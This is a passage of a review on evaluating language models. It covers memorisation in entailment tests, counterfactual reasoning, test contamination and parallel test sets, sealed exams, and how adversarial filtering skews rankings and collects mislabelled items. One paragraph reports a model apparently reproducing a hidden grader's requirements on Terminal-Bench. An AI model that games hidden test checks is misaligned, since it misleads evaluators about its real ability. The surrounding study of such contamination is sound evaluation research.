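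McKenna and colleagues split the examples for each model using that model's answers, so its quirks could have affected the result. To check this, they repeated the analysis with a majority vote of the three models, and large gaps remained (70.8 against 23.5 for GPT-3.5). GPT-4 showed a similar weakness, with an F1 that beat the best score from guessing by 14.8 points when memory helped but by only 5.6 points when it misled. The effect also depends on the dataset. On RTE-1, an older NLI set with more varied sentences, PaLM scored 87.1 when memory helped and 83.4 when it misled.

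Replacing names with types narrowed the gap for every model in the table, but hardly helped the two models that Liu and colleagues tested. It also makes models more likely to use other shortcuts. With names hidden, the average gap between items where phrase frequency points to the right answer and items where it points to the wrong one grew from 10.1 to 16.1 points.

Liu and colleagues rewrite the premise to use the model's memory rather than block it. If the premise is a fact the model has learned and it entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis must also be true, so a model that answers by whether the hypothesis is true will often be right. Where memory favours the wrong answer, the method raised Llama-3-70B's score from 0.0 to 23.8 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.0 to 10.0. Where memory favours the right answer, it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 82.0 to 56.1. It also strengthened the preference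 for common predicates, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the well-known names the models used in the rewrites.

### When using memory is a fault

Some of the answers counted as errors in these experiments are defensible. The correct answer in NLI depends on what a reader would accept given the premise and ordinary knowledge of the world. Someone who knows that Bush was governor of Texas will accept that he is a politician from Texas, whatever the premise says about where he lived. McKenna and colleagues count that answer as an error because they are testing the meaning of predicates, and living in a place doesn't make a person a politician there.

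Knowing that a premise supports a hypothesis is different from knowing that the hypothesis is true. A model can draw the original inference only if it has learned that governors are politicians, so that knowledge is part of the ability being tested. A model that has memorised Bush's career can answer without drawing the inference. In a test of predicate entailment, the answer should therefore stay the same when the names change, but change when the premise no longer supports the hypothesis.

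In practice, whether a model should use what it already knows depends on what the user wants. A model asked whether Google owns YouTube should use what it knows. But if an employee asks what the company's rulebook says about leave, the model should not fill in rules it read elsewhere. McKenna and colleagues warn that models may do this with legal documents and staff rulebooks. Reliance on memory is also hard to detect from the answers. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), existing methods for telling whether a model had relied on memory or on the supplied text had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. A method that used signals from inside the model reached 0.71 to 0.95.

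Whether recall is a problem also depends on what a benchmark is meant to test, as with MMMU's pictures. Recalling old news would help a system answer questions about the news, but it makes BoOQA a worse test of directional entailment.

A model would also be wrong to ignore all background knowledge. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) collects arguments on which formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. One starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". This is valid in standard logic, where a conditional with a false first half counts as true, but an ordinary reader rejects it because the sum has nothing to do with the car. Test instructions that use the word "follows" therefore need to specify which standard applies.

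### Premises that contradict known facts

Counterfactual premises sharpen the distinction because the model must reason from statements that contradict what it has learned. If all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, then all felines are Siamese, even though none of this is true. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CounterLogic from such categories. It has 1,800 arguments in nine logical forms, half valid and half invalid. Among both the valid and the invalid arguments, half the conclusions are true in reality and half are false.

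Eleven models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were tested on CounterLogic and five other datasets. On average, they got 72% right when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it contradicted them, although they were instructed to reason only from the premises. The gap reached 27 points on a set of syllogisms. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, but negation did. It exceeded 30 points for two argument forms that involve negation, including "A or B; not A; therefore B".

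Joishy and colleagues first asked the model whether the conclusion was believable, which reduced the average gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. An instruction to ignore whether the statements were true had barely affected GPT-3.5. Asking a model to identify the conflict may work better than telling it to ignore what it knows, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

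The problem seems to persist. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often justify a plausible but unsupported conclusion even when they reason step by step. In one example, a model used the premises "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds" to support a conclusion about birds and cows that was true but did not follow from them.

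*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it. It found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5.1's bias score was 0.94 for rules with exceptions, but 0.25 for properties that a category inherits from a broader one. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about step-by-step answers, because prompting a model to write out its steps is different from training it to reason at length.

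Open-ended questions are harder to score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3. One recurring failure was premise drift, where an answer reverts to real-world facts. But the score also covers how complete and well connected the explanation is, and the test had no matching questions about the real world for comparison. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.5.

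These studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how well those models reason from false premises. A model may also fail a counterfactual test because it treats an absurd premise as the user's mistake, which may be what most users would want.

### Newly written parallel tests

Changing names or premises helps when a model knows the facts behind an item, but if it has memorised the item itself, researchers need new items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, along with their answers. Counting those problems as wrong cuts the model's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the lower score doesn't measure how many of them it could have solved without having seen them.

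A parallel test can answer that question. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. They made it as follows:

1. Writers saw three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty, measured by the number of steps in the solution, and wrote new ones to match. They used no language models.
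2. Trusted reviewers checked each problem, and other people solved it without seeing the answer. The researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed.
3. A separate quality check left 1,375.
4. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because bigger numbers are harder for models.

One problem asks at what price Lee should sell six shares that he bought at $40 each if he wants to make $24.

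Such a comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. When people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both.

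The first version of the study, from May 2024, reported that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. In Zhang and colleagues' November 2024 revision, the largest drop is 8%. Cruz and Aji (2026) still cite the older figure in *LLM Olympiad*. Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even the models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

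Zhang and colleagues also examined whether memorisation explained the drops. For each model, they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test problems:

(1/c) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

Here c is the number of characters, and a higher value suggests that the model may have seen the text. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores had a fairly low value. The Llemma models had high values and their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores were barely inflated. Developers can also inflate a score without leaking test items by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

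The leading models may have avoided inflated scores because their developers removed test items from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

GSM1k is no longer a fresh test. Zhang and colleagues promised to release it once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest, and the problems are now public on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. It also covers only English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found signs of contamination in 45.5% of the model-language pairs it tested on MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K problems, and in 67.9% of those it tested on PAWS-X, a multilingual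 paraphrase test. If a language has only one such test, contamination leaves no reliable evidence of how well models handle that language.

A newer parallel test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. In a rerun for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but only 62.5% of the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but some of the changed tasks may be harder. Zhang and colleagues largely ruled this out for GSM1k by comparing how well people did on it and on GSM8k.

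Other evidence suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned details of some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether agents can complete tasks on a computer, one task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. Vocal ranges are common musical knowledge, so this match alone is weak evidence. But according to an automatic judge, the model stated hidden requirements while solving tasks in 9 of 63 cases, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

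### Dated material and sealed exams

Tests can also use material that appeared after a model's training ended. Cruz and Aji cite LiveBench, which keeps adding questions from recent sources, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists AntiLeak-Bench, which builds tests automatically from updated facts. BoOQA would suit this approach well, because its program could run on new articles without anyone writing items.

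A recent date doesn't guarantee that the content is new, since this week's news can repeat facts that are decades old. A recent test also loses its protection when developers train a new model on later text. An agent with web access may not need to have seen the test in training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes "search-time contamination", where an agent finds the questions and answers online during the evaluation.

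Keeping the test private avoids most of these leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes scores and a few examples but not the test, so outsiders can't check the questions or work out why a score changed. The test is also not fully private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because evaluators have to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

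Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam that would keep the questions secret only until scoring:

1. The organisers publish the rules, but not the questions or even the types of task.
2. They fix the set of questions and publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file, so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed.
3. Developers commit to one version of their model before any questions become public.
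4. The organisers run every model under the same conditions.
5. They then release the questions, the scoring code and the results.

This prevents developers from tuning a model to the questions or submitting many versions and reporting only the best result. But it relies on developers of closed models to keep to the version they committed to, and each set of questions can be used only once. Sealing the questions also doesn't stop a model from recalling the facts behind them. A sealed BoOQA made from 2012 news would contain new questions about events already covered in the models' training data, so it would also need hidden names or more recent articles.

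## Why scores and rankings stop being comparable

Even when every model answers the same questions under the same conditions, the comparison is unfair if the test's makers used one of those models to choose the questions. Adversarial filtering and model-in-the-loop collection both use a model to select questions. They lower nearly every model's score, but some scores much more than others, so a model's rank can depend on which model the makers used as the adversary.

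### Filtering with 18 different models

Phang and colleagues measured this by repeating the same filtering with 18 adversary models, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters and including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Their filter was AFLite, which deletes items that simple classifiers can predict from the adversary's embeddings. AFLite's inventors had filtered whole datasets before splitting them, but Phang and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect on testing. They therefore trained the classifiers only on training items and deleted every evaluation item that enough of the classifiers got right, with no limit on the number deleted per round. They then fine-tuned each of the 18 models on the full training set and scored it on the remaining evaluation items.

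The first round of filtering usually deleted more than half of the evaluation items. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. The results on SNLI were similar. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed far above chance, perhaps because these tasks were already harder and the classifiers found fewer easy items to delete.

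The models' ranking changed from one adversary to the next. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries distorted it greatly, while on the other two datasets the better models still tended to rank higher. When a model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model almost always fell several places and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

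Some of the reshuffling is noise. Suppose 1,000 items remain and two models each get about 40% of them right. If their errors are unrelated, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 2.2 points, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. With the strongest adversaries, all 18 models were within about 10 points of each other on MNLI and SNLI. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis of benchmark subsets, also reports that tasks about half of the agents pass are the most useful for ranking them, while tasks nearly all fail are of little use. But noise alone doesn't explain the reshuffling, because it would have moved some models up when they served as their own adversary, and none moved up.

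Stronger adversaries also left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, while agreement was high on the items deleted in the first round. Comparisons between models therefore increasingly depended on the most disputed labels.

There is less evidence from test sets that people wrote to fool a model, because only two of the 18 models had been targets of such sets. Phang and colleagues trained the models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance. RoBERTa-large, the kind of model the writers had tried to fool, scored markedly below chance.

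### Why the adversary and its relatives lose

The disadvantage follows from the way the items are chosen:

1. Model A answers every candidate item, and the makers keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. A scores 0% on the set, however accurate it is on the full pool.
3. Any other model loses points only where it repeats one of A's mistakes. Its score is 1 minus the share of A's errors that it also makes.
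4. Models with similar pretraining tend to make similar mistakes, so A's relatives score lower than equally good models of another kind.

Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 items right, and five of the items they get wrong are the same. Model C, an improved relative of A, gets 85 right, and its 15 errors include 12 of A's and four of B's.

| Model | All 100 items (%) | The 20 items that A fails (%) | The 20 items that B fails (%) |
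|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 85 | 40 | 80 |

A and B are equally accurate, but if the test keeps only the items that one of them fails, that model scores 75 points below the other. C is the most accurate of the three, yet it scores 35 points below B on the items that A fails. AFLite filters with simple classifiers instead of the adversary's own answers, so the adversary loses only part of its score, but the filtering still biases the comparison against it.

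A model whose errors were independent of A's would still score 80% on A's set and could look like a breakthrough. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this rewards developers for building models that are "different without being better". For example, a developer could avoid training on any of the adversary's pretraining text so that the new model makes different mistakes.

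Test questions can also be reworded deliberately to lower particular models' scores. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, reworded MMLU questions without changing their meaning. Some changes lowered the scores of certain models while barely affecting others, enough to alter the rankings.

Selection does not always have this effect. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strictly a social bias benchmark selected its questions, and the models' ranking hardly changed. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared tests generated by four families of models and found that models did neither better nor worse on tests from their own family. However, that result covers only models that write items, so it doesn't rule out a bias when a model filters them.

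### Bowman's case against adversarial benchmarks

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI and co-authored the study with 18 adversaries, argues that nobody should use adversarially collected test sets as benchmarks. In the slides for his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he calls adversarial collection "unfixably broken" for that purpose, but accepts it as a promising source of training data and as a way to study how models fail and compare the robustness of existing models.

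One proposed reason that rankings stop being comparable is "ranking artifacts", which are predictable patterns in the rankings that don't come from ability. An abstract for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022) says that adversarial collection can shift rankings arbitrarily against systems that resemble the current best ones.

He also denies that the scores measure absolute ability. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that the same can be done with people. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority because both readings are reasonable, so a test made only of those items would give a careful person 0% even though that person can read.

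Another objection is that these test sets can leave some skills untested. Bowman and Dahl note that filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the adversary has mastered, so a new model that lacks the skill would lose no points. People who write items against a particular model may also concentrate on a few of its weaknesses, which *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes as "overfitting" the model.

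Bowman is particularly concerned about how others cite the scores. He gives the example of a paper that used ANLI results to claim that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that ANLI's writers had selected items the model got wrong. He calls this underclaiming, which means implying that current systems are less capable than they are. Citing the failures of outdated models has the same effect. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage fooled the best reading-comprehension systems. One of those systems had an F1 of 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of the two altered versions. By 2019 XLNet scored 89 and 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limit of current systems.

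Bowman thinks underclaiming backfires, though it can seem like harmless caution or a useful way to discourage the use of risky systems. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't, and may ignore their warnings about real harms, such as bias. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

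*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted questions for expert review only if several leading models had failed them. Those models' low scores on the finished exam therefore reflect this rule as well as the difficulty of the subjects.

Bowman recommends building benchmarks in what he calls the slow and boring way, rather than adversarially. The test's makers decide which kinds of language it should cover, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. Since pretrained models need little extra training data, such a test no longer has to come with hundreds of thousands of training items, and the test itself can be small. Adversarial collection can still help the makers decide what to include.

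### The case for collecting against current models

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dynabench* how ordinary benchmarks fail. Models matched human scores on GLUE, a collection of language tests, within about a year, but still made mistakes on simple examples. They argue that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance, because a system in a critical role has to cope with difficult input too.

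Their platform, Dynabench, runs in a web browser and collects examples in rounds against the current model, as ANLI did. It opened with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7 |
| Favourable, unfavourable or neutral reviews | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9 |

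The last column shows how often people manage to fool a model while working against that same model, which is a different kind of measurement from a score on a fixed test. If people write new items against each model, no model is tested on items selected for another model's mistakes. The rate still depends on how skilled the writers are and what the interface shows them, so Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing it across tasks.

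The Dynabench paper accepts that the collected test items may depend too heavily on the model that writers were trying to fool, and recommends using several models with different designs. Dynabench's fourth round of language inference therefore used two models. The paper also proposes scoring models on all rounds and on good static tests, possibly with more weight on recent rounds, so that writers don't chase one weakness while models forget what they learned earlier. It compares this to software testing, where developers keep old tests when they add new ones.

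They admit there are "no guarantees" for models that don't exist yet, but they assume that a varied group of good models makes roughly the mistakes that will matter for future models. Nie and colleagues similarly intended ANLI to be a challenge "even for as yet undiscovered models and architectures".

Some evidence suggests that the process leads to real improvement. Over four rounds of the hate speech task, the model's error rate fell, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. Cost is a drawback, because many attempts fail to fool the model and people have to check the rest. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues think this could still be good value if the tests last longer.

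More recent support comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 language benchmarks. On 29 of them, the leading models' scores were too close to separate the models reliably. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items were more likely to have this problem, while keeping the test private made no clear difference. The study recommends periodic updates and adversarial collection, among other measures. However, it measures only whether a benchmark separates the leading models, not whether it ranks them correctly. In the example above, the set that A fails separates A, B and C very well, but in the wrong order.

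The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bowman accepts live comparisons between existing models, and he and Dahl suggest holding adversarial competitions alongside a conventional benchmark. Kiela and colleagues want static tests alongside the adversarial rounds. The two sides disagree about whether items collected against current models can fairly rank later ones. The evidence favours Bowman, who doubts that they can. The Dynabench paper reports that ANLI scores did not differ dramatically between models, so the items' dependence on the model they were collected against was "not necessarily a big problem yet". But Phang and colleagues later found that the model used as the adversary scored well below the others.

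### Using several adversaries

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting items by each model's results. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the models. In the 100-item example, there are 35 items that at least one of A and B fails. On those, A and B each score 43% and C scores 63%, which restores the right order. If the makers keep only the five items that both A and B fail, A and B score 0% and C scores 40%.

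Using several adversaries makes the comparison fairer among those adversaries, but either rule can still favour a model of a different kind. A fourth model, with 80 correct answers and errors unrelated to those of A and B, should score about 80% on either selection. It would then beat C, although C is more accurate overall.

Current benchmarks differ in how strictly they filter out questions that models can already answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* logged over 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went on to experts. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests business judgement, uses two models from different families and rejects a question if their answers meet more than 60% of the marking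 criteria on average. This limit keeps questions that the models partly solve, so the models' scores don't start at zero.

Using several adversaries also takes more computing time, and Phang and colleagues point out that it would not solve the problem of disputed labels, since selecting items with any strong adversary favoured those with disputed labels. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to judge how hard the set is.

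Publishing scores on both the original and the filtered set takes less work. A reader who sees that models A and B both score 80% on the full set is less likely to interpret a 75-point gap on the filtered set as a difference in ability. Test makers can also repeat the filtering with another adversary or a different threshold and report whether the ranking changes. Other kinds of test sets can have the same problem. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) found that a small fixed selection of items, chosen using one group of models, was less reliable for ranking models unlike that group.

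### Adjusting for difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo propose a way to work out what a model would have scored on the original set, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023). They sort the items by difficulty, measured by how often a group of earlier models gets each item wrong, and plot the new model's accuracy at each level. The overall score is the average of these accuracies, weighted by the share of items at each level:

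overall score = Σ (share of items at difficulty h) × (accuracy at difficulty h)

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right. If the original set is 80% easy, the model scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. If the new set is only 30% easy, it scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5%. The model's ability is the same on both sets, and anyone who knows its two accuracies and the original shares of easy and hard items can recover the 84%.

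The researchers tested the method on three sets of small pictures, using two kinds of neural network and three ways of adding hard items. On CIFAR-10, a set of photos of ten kinds of object, one network scored 69.1% on a test with extra hard items. The method's estimate of the network's score on the original distribution was 76.4%, and the measured score was 76.7%. The estimates were less accurate when the test's makers had also evened out the number of hard pictures in each class. In one such case, on pictures of clothing, the estimate was 78.8% and the true score was 75.0%.

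That error shows that the method requires the new set's items at each level of difficulty to be a random sample of the original items at that level. Adding hard items chosen by their average difficulty can meet this condition. Filtering against one model generally doesn't, because among items of equal average difficulty, it keeps the ones that model fails. Items that people write from scratch to fool a model, as in ANLI, don't come from an original set, so no weighting can recover a score on such a set.

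### Asking people as well as models

An item can also be hard because it is badly written. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, argue that an adversarial item should be one that skilled people answer correctly and models don't. Their measure, AdvScore, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same table of answers:

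p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is its discriminability, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. An ambiguous question such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" may have the same success rate as a hard but clear one, but its γ will be low because skill hardly helps. AdvScore combines three quantities:

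AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the predicted success rate of skilled people minus that of skilled models, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The penalty δ measures how much the predicted success of the most skilled people varies. The bonus κ raises the score of questions that distinguish between levels of skill, and equals 1 − e^(−γ) when γ is positive.

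For a question with difficulty 1 and γ = 2, skilled people (skill 1.5) would have a 73% chance of answering correctly and skilled models (skill 0.5) a 27% chance, so μ is 0.46. If δ is 0.1, the AdvScore is 0.46 / 1.1 × 1.86, or about 0.78. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using answers from people and ten models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. One dataset was their own AdvQA, for which writers produced 399 questions with live feedback from several models. Editors and expert players then removed the poor questions, leaving 182.

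| Dataset | Content | Margin μ | Penalty δ | Bonus κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia questions written against models | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions written against models | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | True or false claims from a fact-checking game | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions in two steps | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

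The scores also changed as newer models appeared between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe started highest and then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so they no longer count as adversarial, although Bamboogle still separates strong test-takers from weak ones. AdvQA declined the least.

AdvQA's lead may partly reflect when its questions were written and who answered them. Its writers worked in 2023, after the other sets had appeared, and some of its human answers came from teams of trivia experts, whereas Bamboogle's came from crowd workers. Stronger human answerers widen the margin between people and models even if the questions are no harder for models. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well have closed the gap. The method is expensive to keep up to date because it needs many human answers.

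Benchmark makers can use AdvScore to detect when a test set has stopped being adversarial, and the human answers provide a reference that doesn't depend on the adversary. But AdvScore doesn't correct rankings, because an item that only one family of models fails can still have a positive margin, and a leaderboard that includes it will put that family at a disadvantage.

### When the mix of questions changes

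Scores can lose their meaning over time even if no adversary is involved. Suppose a benchmark has questions about facts and questions about reasoning, and a revision replaces many of the factual ones:

| Model | Facts (%) | Reasoning (%) | Old version, 70% facts | New version, 30% facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| Y | 70 | 65 | 68.5 | 66.5 |

Neither model has changed, but X's score drops by 16 points and X no longer leads. Someone who compared X's old score with Y's new one would still think X was better. Filtering often changes the mix of questions in this way. For example, the hand-written filters for VSI-Bench removed most of one type of question and almost none of another. Akhtar and colleagues note that benchmarks can also change through revised splits, new test items or new scoring rules, and that their study did not track such changes.

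Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already cope with changing test sets. The annual machine translation contest WMT uses new texts each time, and nobody compares a score from 2014 with one from 2016. This works if everyone remembers which version a score belongs to, but progress can't be tracked over the long term. Their better answer is to have developers upload their models so that the platform can run old models on new tests, but this is no longer possible for closed models that a company has withdrawn. Publishing a score for each type of question would at least let readers recalculate the total for any mix of types, if the questions within each type stay comparable.

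The share of true items causes a similar problem in tests of entailment. Imagine a model that accepts 80% of the true entailments and 20% of the false ones on every test set. Its precision will still vary, because a set with more false items gives it more chances to accept one wrongly. The last column applies the rescaling used for normalised AUC to this single point on the curve:

| Test set | Share true (%) | Precision (%) | Precision after rescaling |
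|---|---|---|---|
| LevyHolt, directional items | 50.0 | 80 | 60 |
| BoOQA, English | 37.2 | 70 | 53 |
| LevyHolt, all items | 21.9 | 53 | 40 |

Rescaling adjusts for the different results of guessing on each set, but it doesn't make the scores fully comparable, since the same behaviour results in a score of 60 on one set and 40 on another. The true and false items would also have to be weighted before calculating precision, so that the proportion of true items is the same in every set. Even then, scores could differ because the false items in one set are harder to reject than those in another.

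## Wrong and disputed labels among the hard items

Selecting items that models fail can also make a test's answer key less reliable. If the key gives the wrong answer to an item, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and a filter that keeps the items models fail will keep that one. This may be one reason annotators in Phang and colleagues' experiment had disagreed more often about the items that survived the strongest adversaries.

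When a test set keeps only the items that an adversary model gets wrong according to the key, a better adversary leaves a larger share of mislabelled items. Suppose 50 items in a pool of 1,000 have a wrong answer in the key. The adversary fails 10% of the 950 correctly labelled items and disagrees with the key on 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. The filtered set then has 95 correctly labelled items and 45 mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 32%. If a better adversary failed only 2% of the correctly labelled items, the set would have 19 of them and the same 45 mislabelled ones, and the mislabelled share would be 70%.

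### How strict filters collect errors

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as a formula:

error rate among survivors = overall error rate × (share of mislabelled items that survive / share of all items that survive)

For the first adversary above, this is 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.14 = 0.32.

Guo measured the effect on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, where 11.1% of the labels are wrong. When the filter kept only the images that all of 66 classifiers got wrong, 1,892 survived, or 3.8%, and 61% of these had a wrong label. Rearranging the formula gives the share of mislabelled images that survived:

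0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 0.21

About a fifth of the mislabelled images therefore survived. For the rest, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as the key. By the same arithmetic, only 1.7% of the correctly labelled images survived, so a mislabelled image was about 12 times as likely to survive.

Guo identified the wrong labels using two earlier projects in which people had relabelled the whole set. In ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and Guo counts a label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to its class. In ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had suggested. For 86% of the images, the two projects agree on whether the original label is right. ReaL gives higher error rates than ReImageNet, 15.7% overall and 69% among the survivors, but the pattern is the same.

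The study used 103 classifiers: 67 trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 that matched pictures with text without training on ImageNet, and 14 first trained on much larger collections. Guo combined them into 482 filters, varying how many models had to misclassify an image and how many different crops of it each model had to get wrong. The mildest filters used one model and kept every image it misclassified. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label.

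Most filters fell close to one curve. Each time the share of surviving images halved, their error rate rose by a factor of 1.34 when Guo added models and 1.49 when he added views. A curve fitted to the first group of classifiers predicted the error rates for the other two groups to within 2.4 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the curve holds for new models, but all the filters used the same images.

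Many correctly labelled survivors were not hard in the intended sense either. Of all the survivors, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name one of them correctly and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name.

### Where the curve fails

ImageNet-A is a set of photos that ResNet-50 models misclassified. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's validation images, the curve predicted that 60.4% of the remaining images would have wrong labels, but only 24.1% did. The filter let the model choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which made it easier for the model to match an image's label, whether or not that label was correct. Fewer images therefore remained, but the share with wrong labels didn't rise as the curve predicted. With all 1,000 classes, the prediction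 was within 4 percentage points of the actual share.

The published ImageNet-A seems to have no more errors than ImageNet. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, could decide on 140 of 200 images and found wrong labels on 10% of those. The other 60 were unclear, so the true error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. After the filtering, people picked out clear photos of single objects for ImageNet-A, which may have removed many of the errors.

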